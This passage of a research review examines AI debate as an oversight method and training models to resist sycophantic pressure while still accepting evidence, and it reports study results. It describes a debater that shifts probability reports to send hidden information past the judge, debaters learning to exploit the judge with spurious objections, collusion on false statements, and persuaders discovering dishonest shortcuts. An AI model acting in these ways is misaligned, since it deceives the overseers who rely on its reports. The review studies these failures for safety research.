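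The judge's prior belief is at least as good an explanation for why models won more often when defending their own beliefs. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge favoured the same answer to a question in 84.5% of trials on average, across different debaters. If the judge shared most of the debaters' views, it usually agreed with a model defending its own position before the debate began. A different model, GPT-5-chat, rated the arguments that went against the debaters' own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, yet those arguments lost more often. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge was right to prefer the other arguments.

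When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's position, the model often chose to argue for the judge's view. If both debaters did that, neither would challenge the judge's belief.

#### More than one judge

Groups can correct individual errors if their members make different ones. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, probably because copies share their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, the errors of jurors from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that they always fail together. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

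When judges discussed their answers, the premise that truth has the advantage held in panels of different models but not in panels of seven copies of Sonnet. In the mixed panels, a member in the minority abandoned a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1% of the time. In the Sonnet panels, these figures were 8.6% and 16.5%.

### Why the results differ

The experiments compare debate with different things, so their headline numbers don't measure the same effect.

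| Experiment | Judge | What the judge could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People | Only the debaters' account of the story | 8.6-point shift towards the side using a technique |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | Little, as the topics were unfamiliar | 16.3 points above their answers before the debate |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Five proprietary models | Claims they already knew about | 6.3 points below to 5.6 above their earlier answers |
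| Elasky and colleagues | Five models | The whole problem and solution | 0.2 points below to 15.7 above consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | One model | The whole problem and solution | Peak accuracy of the trained solver 2.1 points above training without a critic |

Much of the variation seems to depend on whether the judge can check a claim. If a critic names a test case that a program fails, the judge can verify it. The detective judges could verify little because they saw only the facts the debaters selected. They were right about 52% of the time, averaged over the two speaking orders, which suggests that the better argument had only a very small advantage, so even a modest cue can decide many verdicts.

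The ability to check arguments doesn't help a judge that doesn't use it, as with GPT-OSS-20B. Stronger judges may do better partly because they are less sensitive to cues. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that adding harmless padding to an answer produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 in a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 in stronger MiniMax models. Generalising from one judge to another is therefore risky. Asking a judge to explain its verdict won't reliably show whether a cue influenced it, because model judges often follow cues without mentioning them.

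Debaters also differ in how much they can gain from cues. Most of these experiments used debaters that had not trained against the judge and so may not have discovered its weaknesses. Training gives them thousands of attempts to find them. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A good result from untrained debaters is therefore weak evidence that debate would stay reliable during training.

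Having debaters compete may also be a problem. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify their disagreement together, examine the evidence and either agree or isolate the point that divided them. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Without a reward for winning, models have less reason to use misleading cues, but also less reason to expose a partner's mistake. Irving and colleagues had rejected rewarding both sides for honesty, arguing that the two could collude on false statements that sound consistent.

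### A correct verdict can leave a false impression

Even if debate always led to the right verdict, it could influence the judge in other ways. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a medicine is safe. The medicine is safe, and the honest side could prove this with any of twenty trials, but it always cites the ones run by one manufacturer. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, yet the judge may form an unjustifiably high opinion of that manufacturer.

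Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make a general version of this argument in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater usually has many ways to win, so it can choose one that also serves an aim the judge is not evaluating. They analyse a protocol in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation and the other may challenge it. The judge examines a report only if it is challenged, and rejects it only if the error exceeds a set tolerance. The reporting debater can therefore move its reports slightly up or down to convey information about an unrelated question. Each report reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

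The mathematical argument shows that such a strategy is possible, but it does not show that current models use it. Accuracy is therefore an incomplete test of a debate. An experimenter could also ask judges about related matters before and after the debate, including some that neither side was supposed to argue about. Holland and colleagues propose looking for small errors that persist over many rounds. This would limit the strategy they analysed, but it would require more work from the judge and would not stop a debater from choosing which true things to say.

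## Can a model be trained to resist cues and still accept good arguments?

Debate gives a judge an opponent's objections but does not change the judge. Developers can also train the model that receives the advice. Training it only to abandon fewer correct answers under pressure is not enough, because it can meet that goal by never changing its answer.

Suppose three models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. An adviser then disputes every answer, giving the right answer in the 30 cases where the model was wrong and a wrong answer in the other 70.

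| Hypothetical model | Yield rate | Correction rate | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Selective | 10% | 60% | 81 |
| Gullible | 60% | 90% | 55 |

The selective model loses 7 right answers and gains 18. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c its correction rate and k its yield rate, accuracy changes by

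(1 − a) × c − a × k

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). For the selective model that limit is 86%. If it had started with 90 right answers, the same two rates would have left it with 87, and stubbornness would have been the better policy.

No single score replaces the two rates. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures selectivity by subtracting the yield rate from the correction rate, but recommends reporting both rates as well. In the example, the stubborn model scores 0 and the gullible one 30, although the gullible one ends up with 15 fewer right answers. Counting changed answers is even worse, because it treats every correction as a failure. *FIGS* (2026) ran SYCON Bench, which counts changes this way, on scenarios in which the model had good reason to update, and 14 of the 25 changes the benchmark recorded were correct.

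### Balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, made an early attempt to train for both sides. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn the speaking model wrote several alternative replies. As persuader, it argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and as listener, it followed an instruction to be either accepting or resistant. This produced a tree of possible conversations, in which each reply had a score:

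score = (1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all direct continuations

A reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later. When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the researchers paired them and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Some pairs rewarded keeping a right answer and others giving up a wrong one. The first kind was more common, so the researchers discarded some of those pairs to balance the set. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

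For comparison, some other copies of the model were trained only on accepting and others only on resisting. The test used new conversations built in the same way. The model had to keep a correct answer in half of them and adopt one in the other half.

| Right answers (%) | Mistral 7B, keep | Mistral 7B, adopt | Llama 8B, keep | Llama 8B, adopt | Llama 70B, keep | Llama 70B, adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
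| Before training | 25.3 | 65.6 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only to resist persuasion left all three models almost unable to accept corrections. Balanced training made them much better at keeping right answers, with little or no loss in their ability to accept corrections. Only the largest model improved noticeably at both, although its training data came from conversations between much smaller models.

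When an adversary argued for misinformation over several rounds, Llama 70B adopted it in 60.8% of cases before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. A test of resistance alone would therefore have favoured the resist-only model, even though it accepted only one in seven good corrections.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could then predict with 96% accuracy whether the trained Llama 8B would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it gave to its current answer and the proposed one. How confident the two speakers sounded made no significant difference. This is encouraging for resistance to that peripheral cue, but the results also suggest that the model compared the plausibility of the two answers without assessing the case for either. The analysis can't confirm this because it did not measure argument quality, and the argument may have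 influenced the probabilities. If the model did rely on plausibility, the training should protect it least on subjects it knows little about.

### Training against pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether the usual remedies for sycophancy make models worse at responding to evidence. After the model's first answer, they sent either a pressure message, in which they suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, or an evidence message, in which they supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. For example, a model that credited Tchaikovsky with a violin concerto by Max Bruch received a short encyclopedia passage about the piece.

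A model shows unsupported yielding when it abandons a right answer under pressure, and rational updating when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The yield rate measures how often a model does the first in response to bare claims, and the correction rate measures how often it does the second when given reference notes. Before any training, the four small models' average yield rates ranged from 17% for Qwen3 8B to 74% for Llama 3.2 3B, and their correction rates ranged from 54% to 64%.

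Ma and colleagues used DPO to train each model to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and mathematics (AQuA). A good result is that the model yields to pressure less often and updates on evidence more often.

| Change (points) | Against pressure: yielding | Updating | For evidence: yielding | Updating | Both: yielding | Updating |
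|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

In fact-checking, training a model to resist pressure reduced its updating on evidence more than it reduced its yielding to pressure. On obscure facts there was no trade-off, and even training the model only to respond to evidence made it yield less to pressure.

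Joint training reduced yielding and improved updating in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Updating had to improve on two measures, one using the reference note and the other using the same text presented as the user's own view. The other seven combinations had at least one improvement and one decline, though some declines were tiny, such as half a point for Gemma on EX-FEVER. The main exception was Qwen3, which had yielded least to begin with and yielded more on three of the four sets after joint training.

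These results show that suppressing sycophancy can make a model stubborn, but they are less informative about its ability to judge evidence, because every reference note was correct. A model that believed anything labelled "reference note" would have a perfect updating rate, and training on such notes might teach that habit. The label did affect updating, since presenting the same text as the user's opinion lowered every model's average updating rate by 7 to 15 points.

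#### Separating the two behaviours inside the model

Ma and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. They identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour and found that between 38 and 90% were the same. The two kinds of message also moved the model's internal activity in similar directions, with an average cosine between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

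Some of this similarity may come from neurons that respond to any follow-up message, whether or not it tries to persuade. Each behaviour was compared with a conversation that had no second message, so these neurons would have appeared in both lists. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have been a better baseline.

As a possible remedy, they removed from each direction the part it shared with the other:

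new yielding direction = yielding direction − its projection onto the updating direction

Ma and colleagues did the same for the updating direction, then used the new directions to adjust the model's activity on TruthfulQA. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. But the test had only 120 questions, so a change in one answer could move a rate by one to three points. The best setting for Qwen3 left yielding unchanged and raised each updating rate by 1.3 points, which is about one answer. They describe the remedy as preliminary.

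### Evidence and pressure in the same case

Ma and colleagues put pressure and evidence in separate conversations and had them favour opposite kinds of answer. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varied the two independently and had both favour the same conclusion. In one of its 36 scenarios, the question is whether a patient with an ambiguous respiratory infection should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a new culture showing a high bacterial load, and the pressure is a message that the clinic director expects a prescription today.

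Each has a matched control. In place of the culture result, the file contains a provisional decision to prescribe that awaits a signature. In place of the demand, the director asks to hear the final decision. Crossing the two factors gives four versions of each scenario and two effects:

E = average effect of adding the evidence, with and without pressure

P = average effect of adding the pressure, with and without evidence

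These resemble S and A in the design based on the Missouri experiment, except that P measures a response to a demand rather than to a credential. The models answered with a probability from 0 to 100, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support) or a recommended action on a five-step scale. For choices and actions, the effect is the chance that the added message moved the answer towards the favoured conclusion minus the chance that it moved the answer away, so it runs from −1 to 1.

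| | E (evidence) | P (pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, probability | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, choice | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B, action | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability | 0.6 | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen3's choices followed the evidence more than the director, but its recommended actions followed the director more. If that is a general pattern, a test that measures only a model's beliefs could miss pressure on its recommendations. However, when Guo and Cui ran Qwen3 with different sampling settings, the evidence influenced its recommended actions more than the director did, by 0.30.

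Llama's E is nearly zero because it averages positive effects where the evidence supported the proposition with often negative effects where the evidence opposed it. Llama may not have reliably identified what its probabilities referred to. Spelling this out in the prompt made a third model, Gemma 3 12B, more consistent, but barely improved Llama.

#### Which instructions helped?

Guo and Cui tested seven instructions on 12 of the scenarios. One was to update on new evidence, another was to ignore a stakeholder's authority or urgency when no new fact came with it, and a third combined the two. Others were controls, such as general advice to be careful and an order never to change the initial conclusion.

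The combined instruction clearly helped only Gemma. When the director applied pressure, the instruction raised the effect of evidence on Gemma's probabilities by 23.5 points (95% interval 10.8 to 43.9) and on its choices by 0.56. The estimates for Qwen3 and Llama were also positive, but with so few scenarios they could easily be due to chance.

Telling Gemma to ignore pressure reduced the effect of pressure on its probabilities by 9 points in the requested direction, but increased the total amount of movement by 6.7 points. Some of its answers had started to move away from whatever the director wanted. This is still a response to the cue, as it was with the models that resisted confident users. No instruction clearly made a model both more responsive to evidence and less affected by pressure.

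### Is there a single trade-off?

Hussain and Nielbo argue that their five prompts against conformity only trade a model's resistance to wrong peers against its receptiveness to right ones. A straight line fitted the average results with and without the prompts well (R² between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the dataset), and the slope was negative for almost every model when each was analyzed separately.

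The strongest prompt, which told models to reflect before settling on an answer, raised resistance on the MMLU exam questions by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. The researchers wrote another prompt specifically to avoid this trade-off. It told the model to judge on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it still lowered receptivity by 10.7 points while raising resistance by 4.9.

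By Lee's formula, the reflection prompt improves accuracy despite the two-for-one loss when the model is already right more than 66% of the time. This assumes that the peers always disagree with the model and are right whenever it is wrong.

Their explanation is that a prompt gives a model no way to identify which peers are right. The peers only asserted answers, so a right group and a wrong one looked the same, and the model could only favour its own answer or theirs. The line is therefore nearly a consequence of the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues' rule for weighting evidence worked in two models partly because the prompts contained track records to weigh. New information also helped in the peer experiment. One peer who gave the right answer reduced conformity to an otherwise wrong group from 22.8% to 15.3%, while one who gave a different wrong answer made no reliable difference.

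#### The same pattern in larger models

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar link in stronger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of answers that a user suggested, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, they adopted 27% and 98%. Prompts that warned the models only about users reduced how often they adopted suggestions from both users and reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

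These adoption rates are averages over equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, so they only partly show how selective each model was. Opus could have reached 27% by adopting 54% of the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones, or by adopting 27% of each. Sonnet's 98% is less ambiguous, because it must have adopted at least 96% of the wrong suggestions.

Shapira and colleagues also took two small models and set to zero the 1,000 weights in each that contributed most to agreeing with users. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of following reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with new examples, 70 to 85% were the same. So agreeing with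 users and following reliable sources depend only partly on the same weights, and it may be possible to separate them.

Lee got a starker result by steering Qwen3 4B with an activation direction. One setting cut yielding from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. Steering only when a predictor judged the first answer to be right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9, so the limit in that model was identifying which first answers were right.

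#### Methods that improve both sides

Several results lie off the line. The table compares them with the reflection prompt, using each study's own measures of keeping right answers and accepting corrections.

| Method | Study | Model | Kept right answers (points) | Accepted corrections (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | +25.9 | +7.2 |
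| Balanced training | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | +34.6 | +1.0 |
| Balanced training | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Mistral 7B | +27.7 | −6.4 |
| Joint training, PopQA | Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | +46.9 | +13.5 |
| Reasoning first, derivable subjects | Hussain and Nielbo | Average of 23 | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Longer replies, ARC science questions | Lee | Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | +28.3 |
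| Reflection prompt, MMLU | Hussain and Nielbo | Average of 23 | +7.9 | −15.3 |

The single trade-off therefore holds for prompts that demand an immediate answer to an unsupported claim, but not for every method. Training can overcome this trade-off, probably because it teaches the model to use knowledge it already had. Before balanced training, Llama 8B kept only 27% of right answers in these conversations, so it had a lot of room to improve. Qwen3 8B had less room to improve in Ma and colleagues' experiment and mostly got worse.

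The gains from reasoning and longer replies are less certain. Lee compared replies of at most 96 tokens with replies of up to 1,024, after a challenge that gave no reasons ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). The model had given its first answer without reasoning, so the longer reply was its first chance to work through the problem. It might have corrected as many mistakes if the user had asked for a full solution instead. Hussain and Nielbo's result has the same weakness. They suggest that a search or a calculator would be a stronger independent check than reasoning, but they have not tested this.

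### Resisting titles does not stop false reasons

Training a model to resist the most obvious tricks, such as invented credentials and confident wording, would prevent only some manipulation. In Ni's experiment, even a hedged note from an ordinary participant could overturn almost half of the model's correct answers when the note included a false rationale, so a model that ignored rank and confidence could still be misled by a fluent but false argument.

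People who want to mislead a model can also adapt. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that when developers reward a persuader only for success, it discovers dishonest shortcuts, and training can make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. Starting with honest examples helped only until further training soon brought the dishonest strategies back. If the target model stopped responding to titles, a persuader trained this way would probably turn to invented evidence. Copying the label "reference note" would be another obvious tactic.

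Having the target model reason for itself is only a partial defence. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that a consistent derivation made a model keep the derived answer when someone objected, whether that answer was true or false. A manipulator who gets the model to accept a false derivation early in a conversation may therefore protect the error from later correction.

Neither balanced training nor joint training directly teaches a model to check arguments, because both reward it for reaching the right answer. A model that accepts a true conclusion because of a flawed argument gets the same reward as one that accepts it for a good reason. On familiar questions, a model can get the right answer by comparing the conclusion with what it already knows. Removing an authority direction doesn't teach a model to check arguments either.

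Resisting cues and checking arguments would need different training examples. To reduce the unwarranted influence of cues, a developer could show the model the same fully checkable argument from a professor and from a novice, and reward it for giving the same answer. To teach checking, the developer could pair a valid argument with a broken one for the same conclusion, and reward the model for relying only on the valid one and naming the flaw in the other. The second set of examples should include subjects the model doesn't know well, where plausibility is a poor guide.

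The tests also have to be separate, because a model can pass one and fail the other. For example, the models in Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats largely ignored seniority but accepted impossible statistics.
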